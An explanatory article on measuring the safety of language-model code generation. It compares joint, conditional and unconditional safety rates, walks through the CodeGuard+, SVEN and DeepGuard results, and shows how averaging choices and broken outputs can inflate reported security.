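# Measuring safety among correct answers: joint and conditional rates in the evaluation of language models

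## Five rates from one table of results

A language model is an AI system that writes text, including computer programs, in response to instructions. Developers and buyers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Two models, or one model before and after a change, can then be tested on the same questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a set an "evaluation" and says in a footnote that others prefer "benchmark". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI.

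Benchmarks usually score whether an answer does what the task requires. Some also score whether it is safe, which means different things in different fields. A safe program has no weakness an attacker could exploit. A safe office agent, meaning a model that operates software by itself, finishes the job without leaking private data.

When each answer is scored for both correctness and safety, an evaluator can report the share of all answers that are safe, the share of all answers that are both correct and safe, or the share of correct answers that are safe. These rates can rank two systems in opposite orders, and a change can raise two of them without making any correct answer safe.

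### Two tests for one answer

A coding task might ask for a function that takes a file name from a user and returns the contents of that file from one particular folder. A functional test checks the program's intended behaviour on ordinary input, here by requesting a file that exists and checking that the program returns its contents. A security test runs the same program on input an attacker might choose, such as a file name that leads to a private file outside the folder, and checks that the program refuses. Code can pass either test and fail the other. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran such pairs of tests on programs from 32 models and recorded the two results separately.

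Other benchmarks use a static analyser instead of running the attack. This tool searches a program's text for patterns known to be insecure, so it misses any weakness its rules do not describe. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier check of code from the assistant GitHub Copilot, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. "Safe" in a benchmark means that one particular test found no fault, so the accuracy of every rate below depends on the accuracy of that test.

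*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) points out that most earlier studies of secure code measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another. The security tasks mostly came without functional tests, and the functional tasks were too simple to provoke a weakness. Nobody could tell from such a study whether the secure programs worked. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to write code that creates files containing random numbers. It first produced a working program with weaknesses on three lines. With a security method switched on, it produced only some import lines and a function declaration. That output passes every security test because it contains nothing to attack.

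A security method of this sort is an intervention, which here means any change intended to make a model safer. It may be fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), an addition to the prompt, or a decoding rule, which alters how the model picks each next piece of text.

### The table and its rates

When both tests run on the same answers, each answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
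|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | a | b |
| **Incorrect** | c | d |

The letters stand for numbers of answers, and N is their total. The rates are fractions of these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate, P(correct) | (a + b) / N | How often does the model do the task? |
| Unconditional safety rate, P(safe) | (a + c) / N | How often is the output harmless, whether or not it works? |
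| Joint rate, P(correct and safe) | a / N | How often does a user get an answer that is fit for use as it stands? |
| Conditional safety rate, P(safe given correct) | a / (a + b) | If an answer works, how likely is it to be safe? |
| Unsafe-success rate, P(correct and unsafe) | b / N | How often does the user get something that works and is dangerous? |

The unsafe-success rate is the correctness rate minus the joint rate. Santos de Moura and colleagues call it the functionality-security gap when a model has a single attempt per task. For the newest flagship models in their study, this gap ranges from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

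The joint rate and the conditional rate share a numerator and differ in what they divide by. A simple identity connects them, in which the upright bar reads "given":

P(correct and safe) = P(correct) × P(safe | correct)

The joint rate is the pass rate times the conditional rate or, in the table's notation, a/N = (a + b)/N × a/(a + b). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the functional tests in 94% of attempts, but 28% of all attempts passed and were unsafe. Its joint rate is therefore 66%, and its conditional rate is 66/94, or about 70%.

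The identity is exact when the conditional rate is a pooled ratio, meaning the evaluator divides totals over the whole benchmark. Some evaluators instead calculate the share within each task and then average over tasks. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) averages this way, with a zero for any task the model never solved, and for one model the product is 61% while the joint rate is 70%. If a model gets nothing right, a + b is zero and the pooled conditional rate is undefined.

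Conditional rates are commonly used for generated code, and there is a decent argument for them. Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, argues that a rate over all answers confounds coding ability with security. A model that solves few tasks can have a low unsafe-success rate simply because it has few successes that could be unsafe. For example, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, compared eighteen robot-control models on tabletop tasks. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest unsafe-success rate, 10.8%, and many of its unsafe runs were also failures. Dividing by successes removes that advantage. *DeepGuard* (2026), a paper on secure code generation, goes further and claims that the conditional rate isolates a model's knowledge of security from its general problem-solving ability.

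### An intervention that only breaks things

The stronger claim fails in a small invented example. Of 100 answers, 60 are correct, and half of those are safe. The other 40 do nothing, so they count as safe. An intervention then breaks 5 of the safe correct answers and 20 of the unsafe correct ones. Those 25 answers now do nothing either, so they also count as safe. The last column of the table shows a different intervention on the original answers, which makes 20 of the unsafe correct ones safe and changes nothing else.

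| | Before | After breaking 25 | After repairing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| Correct and unsafe | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Incorrect, counted as safe | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| Correctness rate | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| Unconditional safety rate | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Joint rate | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| Conditional safety rate | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| Unsafe-success rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |

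The breaking intervention made no working answer safe, yet the unconditional rate rose from 70% to 90% and the conditional rate from 50% to 71% (25 of 35). Only the joint rate, which fell from 30% to 25%, and the correctness rate got worse. The unconditional rate and the unsafe-success rate are also the same for the breaking intervention as for the repairing one, so neither rate can be used to distinguish breaking answers from repairing them.

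The 71% figure is still correct. A developer who runs functional tests on every answer and discards the failures does face better odds with the remaining answers, 71% instead of 50%. But it is a mistake to read the rise as evidence that the model has learned something about security. Dividing by the number of correct answers adjusts for how many there are but not for which ones they are, and here the intervention changed which answers were correct.

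### When the two rates disagree

In the example, the original model ranks first on the joint rate, but the altered model ranks first on the conditional rate. A ranking reversal occurs when changing the metric changes the order of two models or interventions, and the product identity gives the exact condition for it.

Write C for the correctness rate and q for the conditional rate before the intervention, and C′ and q′ for the same rates afterwards. The joint rate goes from C × q to C′ × q′. It falls when C′ × q′ < C × q, and dividing both sides by C′ × q turns this into q′/q < C/C′. The conditional rate rises when q′/q > 1. Both happen together when

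1 < q′/q < C/C′

The joint rate falls while the conditional rate rises only when the conditional rate rises by a smaller factor than correctness falls. In the example, the conditional rate rose by a factor of 1.43 (from 50% to 71.4%) while correctness fell by a factor of 1.71 (from 60% to 35%). If correctness does not fall, this reversal cannot occur, because any rise in the conditional rate also raises the joint rate. When correctness rises, the opposite reversal is possible, and a more capable model can have a higher joint rate even though a smaller share of its correct answers is safe.

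The condition is even easier to meet when an intervention repairs nothing. Suppose it breaks a share s of the safe correct answers and a share u of the unsafe correct ones. The conditional rate rises whenever u is larger than s, because a larger proportion of the remaining correct answers are then safe. The joint rate falls whenever s is above zero. The reversal therefore occurs whenever the intervention breaks some of the safe correct answers and a larger share of the unsafe ones. In the example, s is one sixth and u is two thirds.

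Findings by Dai and colleagues suggest that real interventions behave a little like this. They found that methods for secure code often delete the vulnerable lines or produce "garbage code" unrelated to the task. Deleting vulnerable lines affects only unsafe programs, and it may well remove the code that performs the task.

The same pattern appears in published results. Gadey and colleagues list results for the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with and without INDICT, a method in which a safety critic and a helpfulness critic guide the writing of the code. INDICT raised the unconditional safety rate from 68.7% to 84.4%, but it lowered the correctness rate from 85.1% to 48.1% and the joint rate from 61.2% to 40.4%. Dividing the joint rate by the correctness rate gives a conditional rate of about 72% without INDICT and 84% with it. The conditional rate therefore rose by a factor of 1.17, well short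 of the 1.77 needed to offset the loss of correctness. A reader who saw only the unconditional and conditional safety rates would take INDICT for a clear improvement, although a user would get a correct and safe program about a third less often.

Totals like these cannot show which individual answers changed. INDICT may have repaired some programs and broken many more. To find out, an evaluator has to follow the same answers through the intervention, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) did in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. They tested 465 finished programs and, when a test failed, gave the model a structured report of the failure so it could revise the program. They then evaluated the results with separate tests that were never shown to the model. Forty programs were fully repaired, going from correct but unsafe to correct and safe, and 8 lost functionality.

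The invented example has no answers that are both incorrect and unsafe, but outside code that cell of the table can be the largest. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four robot-control models carry out 97 simulated tasks, each with a built-in hazard. With the plain instruction, the robots completed the task in 33.7% of runs and violated the safety condition in 69.7%. Only 23.9% of runs were unsafe successes, so nearly 46% were both unsuccessful and unsafe. When the instruction spelled out the hazard, the unsafe-success rate improved to 16.1%, but the other rates worsened. Correctness fell to 22.0%, the joint rate from 9.8% to 5.9%, the conditional rate from about 29% to 27%, and the unconditional rate from about 30% to 28%. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in unsafe successes mainly to fewer successes overall.

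None of these tricks raises the joint rate, because an answer that does nothing never counts towards it. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* that it is the figure researchers should optimise. However, the survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) warns that the same joint score can arise from different failure profiles. A model has a joint rate of 30% if it solves 60 tasks in 100 and leaves half of its solutions open to attack, but also if it solves 30 and leaves none open. The second model is weaker, but it never gives its users working code that is open to attack. The correctness rate distinguishes the two models, and adding the unconditional safety rate lets a reader reconstruct all four cells of the table.

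## The first joint metrics for secure code: CodeGuard+

Before 2024, researchers who tried to make generated code more secure usually scored it for security alone. This procedure goes back to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic test of GitHub Copilot. The team wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious way of completing it would introduce a known weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile, and checked the rest only for that task's intended weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs they checked were vulnerable.

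Pearce and colleagues did not check whether the programs Copilot wrote worked. If a task asked for code that deletes a database record and Copilot wrote code that adds one, the result could still count as free of the weakness. So could a program that built a dangerous database command but stopped before sending it. This approach suited a study of how often Copilot writes vulnerable code, because it guarded against overstating the rate. It works badly for testing a defence, because useless programs without the weakness make the defence look more effective.

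He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, used the procedure this way. Their method, SVEN, puts a prefix, a short sequence of trained numbers, before the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. The prefix leaves the model unchanged and adds only about 0.1% to its size. For each of 18 test tasks, they drew 25 completions, removed duplicates and programs that did not compile, and ran CodeQL on the rest. SVEN's security rate is the share of these unique, compiling programs that are secure. For the model CodeGen-2.7B, the prefix raised this rate from 59.1% to 92.3%.

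He and Vechev also measured correctness, but on HumanEval, a separate set of general programming problems. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt fell by about one sixth, from 14.0% to 11.7%. They considered this drop acceptable.

### Two faults in the old rate

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, identified two faults in SVEN's security rate. The first comes from removing duplicates. Suppose a model writes ten programs that all compile, and nine are copies of the same vulnerable program while one is secure. Removing the duplicates leaves one vulnerable and one secure program, so the security rate is 50%, even though a developer who asks this model for a program gets a secure one 10% of the time.

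Duplicates were common in the SVEN experiments. On one task, which asks for an array element with a check that the index is in range, CodeGen-2.7B produced an average of only 5.2 distinct programs from 25 attempts, and about 83% of those were secure. The published counts do not show which programs the model repeated, so it is unclear whether most of the 25 completions were secure or vulnerable. A model tends to repeat programs to which it assigns a high probability, so the filter removes many copies of the programs a user is most likely to receive.

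The second fault is that the rate ignores correctness. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the program should check whether a web address responds, but the SVEN-tuned model added only comments, which the computer skips. Such a program compiles, and an analyser finds no vulnerability in it, so it counts as secure.

Measuring correctness and security on the same tasks does not solve the problem if the results are reported separately. *SALLM* (Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos, 2024) provides functional and security tests for 100 Python tasks. One of its metrics is the chance that at least one of several generated programs is vulnerable. StarCoder did best on this metric. With three programs per task and little randomness in the sampling, it scored 34.6%, against 50% to 55% for the four other models. But it solved only 15.2% of the tasks in three attempts, while the others solved between 34% and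 50%. Much of its apparent security may come from code that did nothing useful.

Siddiq and colleagues ranked models on both properties by taking the harmonic mean of a correctness score and a security score, an average that lies closer to the smaller score. This penalises a model that does badly on either, but the joint rate can't be calculated from it. If half of a model's programs are correct and half are secure, the harmonic mean is 50%. The joint rate could be 50%, if the correct programs are also the secure ones, or zero, if none of the correct programs is secure.

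### A benchmark with both tests

Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+ to measure the joint rate directly. The benchmark has 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python, covering 34 weakness types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. They adapted 31 prompts from Pearce and colleagues and took 60 from another security benchmark, then wrote functional tests, also called unit tests, for all 91.

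Many of the old prompts were too vague to test. One asked for code to "unsubscribe" an email address from a database, without saying what that involved. The new version asks for code that deletes the address from a particular table, and the test checks that the address is gone. A program counts as secure only if neither of two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, reports a weakness. For some Python prompts, the unit test checks only whether the program calls a suitable function with the right arguments, so "correct", like "secure", is a limited standard here.

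### The three metrics

Fu and colleagues started from pass@k, the usual measure of correctness for generated code. It estimates the chance that at least one of k programs passes the unit tests. The standard method draws a larger number of programs, n, and calculates how often a random k of them would include at least one that passes. This gives a less noisy estimate than drawing only k programs once.

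Call the number of programs that pass the unit tests p, and the number that pass both the unit tests and the security check j. The expression "n choose k" stands for the number of different groups of k programs that one can pick from n. If p programs pass, then n − p fail, and the share of groups made up entirely of failures is (n − p choose k) divided by (n choose k). Subtracting this from 1 gives pass@k. The two new metrics use the same reasoning with different counts:

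- secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs is both correct and secure.
- secure@k_pass is the chance that at least one of k *correct* programs is secure.

The table gives a worked example in which a model wrote ten programs for one prompt (n = 10). Six pass the unit tests (p = 6), and three of those are also secure (j = 3).

| Metric | Formula for one prompt | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
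| pass@k | 1 − (n − p choose k) / (n choose k) | 1 − 4/10 = 60% | 1 − 6/45 = 87% |
| secure-pass@k | 1 − (n − j choose k) / (n choose k) | 1 − 7/10 = 30% | 1 − 21/45 = 53% |
| secure@k_pass | 1 − (p − j choose k) / (p choose k) | 1 − 3/6 = 50% | 1 − 3/15 = 80% |

A benchmark's score is the average over its prompts. When k = 1, the formulas for a single prompt reduce to the correctness rate p/n, the joint rate j/n and the conditional rate j/p. The correctness rate times the conditional rate equals the joint rate, as in 60% × 50% = 30%.

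The identity fails for larger k (87% × 80% is 69%, not 53%), and the conditional metric becomes harder to use. In this example, its value is 80% for k = 2 even though half of the correct programs are vulnerable. A developer with two working programs would still have to find out which of them, if either, is secure. The CodeGuard+ experiments use k = 1 throughout.

### SVEN on the new benchmark

Fu and colleagues tested CodeGen-2.7B with and without the SVEN prefix. They first used nucleus sampling, a common decoding rule that picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the most likely candidates. They drew ten programs per prompt and repeated the experiment ten times.

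| | CodeGen-2.7B | With SVEN | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN's security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% | +18.26 |
| Conditional rate (secure@1_pass) | 40.86% | 51.80% | +10.94 |
| Joint rate (secure-pass@1) | 26.07% | 29.14% | +3.07 |
| Correctness rate (pass@1) | 49.89% | 42.95% | −6.94 |

All three security measures improved, so the ranking does not reverse, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the metric. A user's chance of getting a program that was both correct and secure rose by 3 points, while the old rate rose by 18.

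The unsafe-success rate, which is the correctness rate minus the joint rate, fell 10 points with SVEN, from 23.8% to 13.8%. SVEN made working code more secure, but only 3 points of that drop corresponded to a net gain in programs that were both correct and secure. The other 7 were matched by a fall in the correctness rate.

The 3-point gain is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.8 points either way for each model. Those intervals don't measure how the result would change with a different set of prompts.

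The change of metric accounts for only part of the difference between SVEN's original 92.3% and its joint rate of 29.14%. Even the old security rate was only 71.91% on CodeGuard+. The new benchmark has different prompts and a second analyser, and 58 of its 91 prompts concern weaknesses that SVEN's training data did not cover.

Fu and colleagues compared the SVEN-tuned model with the original model on 33 prompts about weaknesses from SVEN's training data, where the method should do best. On 11 of them, the tuned model had a lower joint rate even though its old security rate was equal or higher. One of these prompts asks for a web page that greets a user by name. SVEN raised the old rate on it from 22.8% to 100%, while the joint rate fell from 18% to 4%. The joint rate fell most on the task of unsubscribing an email address. In one of SVEN's answers to that task, the program sends the database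 the incomplete command "SELECT?", which an attacker cannot exploit but which also fails to unsubscribe the address.

Changing the decoding rule, without any security training, raised the original model's joint rate more than SVEN did. Beam sampling keeps several partial programs at once and extends the promising ones. Switching CodeGen-2.7B from nucleus to beam sampling raised its joint rate by 7.7 points, from 26.07% to 33.77%, mostly because more of its programs worked. With beam sampling, SVEN's joint rate was 2.53 points higher than the original model's.

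### Averaging over tasks

The published figures do not fit the product identity. Under nucleus sampling, CodeGen-2.7B had a correctness rate of 49.89% and a conditional rate of 40.86%. Their product is 20.4%, but the joint rate in the same table is 26.07%. Dividing that joint rate by the correctness rate gives a conditional rate of about 52%, about 11 points higher than the published one.

The difference arises because Fu and colleagues calculated each metric within each prompt and then took the mean over all 91 prompts. Every prompt had ten programs, so this gives the same correctness and joint rates as pooling all the programs. The conditional rate differs because the number of correct programs varies between prompts, yet a prompt with one correct program counts as much in the average as a prompt with ten.

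When a model generates no correct programs for a prompt, the conditional rate is zero divided by zero. Fu and colleagues set it to zero. A hypothetical benchmark of three tasks shows the effect.

| | Correct programs out of 10 | Correct and secure | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Task B | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The pooled ratio is 9 secure programs out of 12 correct ones, or 75%. The per-task average over the two solved tasks is 65%. With a zero for task C, the per-task average is 43%.

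Now suppose the model gets one program right for task C, and that program is secure. The pooled ratio rises only from 75% to 77% (10 out of 13). The average with the zero rule rises from 43% to 77%, because task C now scores 100% instead of 0%. One more correct program out of thirty has raised this average by about 33 points, even though it is supposed to leave correctness out.

The per-task average with the zero rule equals the average over solved tasks multiplied by the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. In the example, that is 65% × 2/3 = 43%. The second factor measures correctness. If the working programs of two models never contain vulnerabilities, both models should have a conditional rate of 100%, even if one solves every task and the other solves half. The zero rule gives the second model 50%.

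The rule also gives task C a score of zero whether all ten programs fail or all ten work but are vulnerable. The user gets nothing useful in the first case and working code that an attacker can exploit in the second.

Even so, the zero rule prevents a model from scoring well by solving only a few easy tasks securely, and prevents an intervention from raising the average by making the model fail completely at its least secure tasks. But an intervention can still raise the average by breaking only the vulnerable programs within a task. In task B, breaking the one vulnerable program would raise the task's conditional rate from 50% to 100%, and the average with the zero rule from 43% to 60%.

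A conditional rate that scores tasks with no correct program as zero cannot separate security from problem-solving ability. *DeepGuard* uses this rule, although it claims that the conditional rate does separate them. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule.

### When the averaging changes the result

The choice of average can change the direction of a result as well as its size. The next table compares the published conditional rates with the pooled ratios, which are the published joint rates divided by the published correctness rates.

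| Model and decoding rule | Correctness rate | Joint rate | Published conditional rate | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, nucleus | 49.89% | 26.07% | 40.86% | 52.3% |
| CodeGen-2.7B, beam | 61.35% | 33.77% | 37.26% | 55.0% |
| SVEN, nucleus | 42.95% | 29.14% | 51.80% | 67.8% |
| SVEN, beam | 55.24% | 36.30% | 40.84% | 65.7% |

With beam sampling, the published rate for CodeGen fell from 40.86% to 37.26%, indicating that its correct programs became less secure, while the pooled ratio rose from 52.3% to 55.0%. For SVEN, both figures fell, the published rate by 11 points and the pooled ratio by about 2. Per-task averaging also reduces SVEN's advantage over CodeGen under nucleus sampling, from about 16 points in the pooled ratio to 11 in the published rate.

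The gap between the joint and conditional rates may help explain why beam sampling lowers the published rate. Within a single prompt, the two rates are equal when every program works, and the joint rate is lower when some fail. For CodeGen, the published conditional rate is 14.8 points above the joint rate with nucleus sampling but only 3.5 points above it with beam sampling. So with beam sampling, if a prompt had any correct and secure programs, nearly all of its programs tended to work.

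Nucleus sampling gives more varied programs, occasionally including a correct one for a prompt where most attempts fail. If only one program in ten works and it is secure, the prompt scores 100% on the conditional rate, but without that program it scores zero. Beam sampling probably produced fewer of these isolated successes, which would lower the per-task average even as the total number of correct programs rose. Confirming this would require the number of prompts with no correct program under each decoding rule, which the published results table does not list.

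### Constrained decoding

As an alternative to SVEN, Fu and colleagues proposed constrained decoding, which requires no further training of the model. A person who knows which weakness is likely in a task lists phrases that the program must contain or avoid. For a C program that turns numbers into text, the list requires the function snprintf, which limits how much it writes to memory, and forbids sprintf, which does not.

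Fu and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing the lists. Constrained beam sampling writes the program from left to right. At each step it avoids tokens that could lead to a forbidden phrase and pushes some of the partial programs towards a required one. MuCoLA, a method from research on ordinary text, starts from a complete sequence of tokens and repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the result likely under the model and consistent with the constraints. For technical reasons, they could run MuCoLA only on the model StarCoder2-3B.

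| StarCoder2-3B with | Correctness rate | Joint rate | Published conditional rate | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 70.80% | 38.88% | 52.13% | 54.9% |
| Beam sampling | 77.62% | 46.12% | 47.89% | 59.4% |
| Constrained beam sampling | 70.79% | 59.56% | 59.76% | 84.1% |
| MuCoLA | 46.07% | 39.60% | 66.66% | 86.0% |

MuCoLA has the highest conditional rate (66.66%) and the highest score on SVEN's old security rate (80.17%). The ranking reverses on the joint rate, where MuCoLA is 20 points behind constrained beam sampling and about level with plain nucleus sampling, which has no security measures. More than half of MuCoLA's programs failed the unit tests.

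Fu and colleagues attribute this to differences between code and ordinary text. MuCoLA had trouble distinguishing square brackets from round ones, which matters much more in a program than in ordinary text. It also struggled to put required phrases in the right place. For example, a program must check that it has been given memory before using that memory, and a check placed after the first use doesn't prevent the error.

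MuCoLA still ranks first on the pooled ratios, but its lead over constrained beam sampling shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.8, so the two methods were about equally secure among working programs. MuCoLA produced fewer programs that worked but were vulnerable, 6.5% of the total against 11.2%. That difference might matter to someone who fears vulnerable code far more than failure, but only 46% of MuCoLA's programs were correct, against 71% for constrained beam sampling.

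For constrained beam sampling, the published conditional rate (59.76%) and the joint rate (59.56%) are almost identical. Only 71% of the programs were correct, so a conditional rate pooled over all correct programs would be well above the joint rate. The published rates are so close because prompts with secure working programs had almost no incorrect programs, and the zero rule made prompts with no working programs count as zero in the conditional average, as they do in the joint one.

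### A second selection

The two rows for constrained decoding are not directly comparable with the other two. For each prompt, Fu and colleagues generated programs until ten satisfied the constraints or until they had made 100 attempts (30 for MuCoLA). They calculated the rates on the compliant programs only. If no program complied, the prompt scored zero on every metric.

Even the joint rate is therefore conditional in these rows. It is the share of *compliant* programs that are correct and secure. Suppose the model needs 40 attempts to produce ten compliant programs, and six of those are correct and secure. The joint rate for that prompt is 60%, but only 6 of the 40 attempts, or 15%, led to a compliant program that was fit for use. (The pooled ratios in these rows are also approximate, because some prompts may have fewer than ten compliant programs.)

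A developer could apply the same selection in practice, since checking whether a program contains a phrase is easy to automate, though it takes extra computing time. So 59.56% is a fair estimate for someone willing to keep generating until a program complies. But the rows for nucleus and beam sampling include every program the model wrote, so the gap between 46.12% and 59.56% combines the effects of changing the decoding rule and discarding programs. The results table has no row for ordinary beam sampling with the programs that break the constraints discarded, which would separate the two effects.

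The same caution applies to the paper's larger comparisons. CodeGen-2.7B with constrained beam sampling reached a joint rate of 51.25%, against 36.30% for SVEN with ordinary beam sampling. Using SVEN with the constraints gave 46.26%, less than the constraints alone, and Fu and colleagues suspect that SVEN's loss of correctness is the reason. All the open models except SVEN also beat GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, which scored 47.45%. GPT-4 had no list of phrases chosen for each task, and it was instructed to write code that compiles and is free of errors, with no mention of security.

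## Comparing security training methods: the DeepGuard results

Later papers adopted the CodeGuard+ metrics. *DeepGuard* applies them to six interventions on five small open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Coder (3B and 7B), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B and 6.7B) and Seed-Coder-8B. The test set is a subset of CodeGuard+. The main text gives its size as 18 tasks, but the appendix lists 17, which fits the published percentages. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, and a program counts as secure if CodeQL finds no weakness.

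### The six interventions

The simplest intervention is a prompt that tells the model to write safe code. SVEN puts a trained prefix in front of the prompt. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model to write working code, to imitate secure programs and to make vulnerable ones less likely. CoSec leaves the model unchanged and runs a smaller, security-trained model beside it to adjust the probability of each next token. Constrained decoding, the method from the CodeGuard+ paper, uses lists of required and forbidden phrases.

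DeepGuard, the paper's own method, has a training stage and a writing stage. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and most security training takes its signal from the last one. DeepGuard combines the top four layers and passes the result to a small network, the security analyser, which scores each token between 0 and 1. The training data are 803 pairs of programs, one vulnerable and one secure, that do the same job. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

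- The security loss is high unless the secure program scores above its vulnerable twin by a set margin.
- The fluency loss is high when the model predicts the secure programs badly.
- The stability loss is high when the model's predictions drift away from those of the original model.

Training also produces a list that scores every token by how much more often it occurs in secure programs than in vulnerable ones. On this list "subprocess", a safer way to run system commands in Python, scores 0.75, and "format", often used to build dangerous commands, scores −1. When the model writes a program, DeepGuard uses these scores to make high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, a step the paper calls guided inference. The adjustment is stronger when the analyser gives the prompt a low security score.

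### SafeCoder on the smaller Qwen model

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B are as follows.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Correctness rate | Conditional rate | Joint rate | Unsafe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.00% | 76.47% | 69.59% | 21.41% |
| Security prompt | 85.41% | 72.93% | 62.29% | 23.12% |
| SVEN | 83.00% | 84.90% | 70.47% | 12.53% |
| SafeCoder | 63.94% | 82.34% | 52.65% | 11.29% |
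| CoSec | 82.06% | 76.85% | 63.06% | 19.00% |
| Constrained decoding | 88.82% | 80.13% | 71.18% | 17.64% |
| DeepGuard | 86.65% | 93.21% | 80.76% | 5.89% |

SafeCoder ranks third of seven on the conditional rate and last on the joint rate. Its conditional rate is about 6 points higher than the original model's, but its joint rate is 17 points lower. The reversal condition holds easily because correctness fell by a factor of 1.42, while the conditional rate rose by a factor of only 1.08.

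The share of SafeCoder's programs that worked fell to 63.94%, so its joint rate would have been below the original model's 69.59% even if every working program had been secure.

Out of every 100 programs, SafeCoder produced about 17 fewer that were correct and secure, and 10 fewer that were correct and vulnerable. An intervention could produce these figures by breaking 24% of the secure working programs and 47% of the vulnerable ones without repairing any, or by repairing some programs and breaking more.

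CoSec reverses as well, though less dramatically. Its conditional rate is 0.4 points above the original model's and its joint rate 6.5 points below.

### The other four models

SafeCoder's results on all five models show how much the measured security rates depend on correctness. Each cell gives the original model's rate, then the rate with SafeCoder.

| Model | Correctness rate | Conditional rate | Joint rate |
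|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.00 → 63.94% | 76.47 → 82.34% | 69.59 → 52.65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.94 → 79.76% | 76.45 → 84.51% | 61.88 → 67.41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 81.65 → 65.88% | 69.81 → 79.20% | 57.00 → 52.18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.35 → 68.71% | 75.27 → 84.59% | 68.76 → 58.12% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.88 → 81.06% | 72.77 → 92.31% | 61.76 → 74.82% |

The conditional rate improved on every model, but the joint rate improved only on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B, where correctness fell by less than 4 points. On the other three, SafeCoder had the lowest joint rate of all the methods.

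Applying six interventions to five models gives 30 comparisons with an original model. The two rates moved in opposite directions in six of them, and each time the conditional rate rose while the joint rate fell. Three of the six are on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with the security prompt, SVEN and SafeCoder. The SVEN case is marginal, since its joint rate is only 0.7 points below the original model's. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B had no such reversals.

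For each model, the same method also comes first on both the joint and conditional rates. That method is DeepGuard for the two Qwen models and Seed-Coder, and constrained decoding for the two DeepSeek models. The paper's text says DeepGuard has the best conditional rate on all five models, but its table contradicts this. On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, constrained decoding scored 92.86% and DeepGuard 84.91%. On the 6.7B model, constrained decoding scored 86.57% and DeepGuard 79.52%, and SafeCoder also scored higher than DeepGuard.

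Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. There are only 17 tasks, so each one accounts for 5.9 percentage points of the joint rate. Having 100 programs for each task does not help much, because the researchers sampled with very little randomness and many of the programs are probably near-copies.

Large differences may also not replicate. Wang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, repeated the SafeCoder training with its original data and default settings and tested the results on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B trained with SafeCoder had a correctness rate of 84.2%, compared with 63.94% in *DeepGuard*, and it beat the original model on both the conditional rate (92.5% against 74.9%) and the joint rate (77.9% against 66.5%). The reversal also disappeared on both DeepSeek models. The original Qwen model scored within about 3 points of its earlier figures, so most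 of the discrepancy must come from how the two teams trained or ran SafeCoder. The reversal in *DeepGuard* therefore applies to one set of trained models and is a poor basis for rejecting SafeCoder in general.

In the rerun, DeepGuard itself raised the conditional rate from 68.5% to 99.2% on StarCoder2-3B, a model that its paper did not test. But correctness fell from 89.4% to 60.0%, so the joint rate fell from 61.2% to 59.5%.

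### The same name for a different average

The appendix of *DeepGuard* defines the conditional rate as CodeGuard+ does, as a per-task average with a zero for unsolved tasks, but the published figures are pooled ratios. For the original Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 91.00% × 76.47% is 69.59%, the joint rate in the table. The product matches the joint rate to within 0.02 points in all 35 rows of the main table. A per-task average would not produce this match, as the CodeGuard+ figures showed. The product also matches the joint rate in the figures of Wang and colleagues, although they too print the per-task formula.

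SVEN scores 84.90% here and 51.80% in CodeGuard+, but the two figures are averaged differently even though the metrics share a name. The pooled ratio from the CodeGuard+ data is 67.8%, so about half of the difference comes from the averaging. The rest combines the effects of a different model, a different set of tasks and the use of one analyser instead of two, so the difference does not by itself show that SVEN works far better on newer models.

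Pooling also removes the zero rule's protection against interventions that make a model fail completely at its least secure tasks.

### Does the rate isolate security knowledge?

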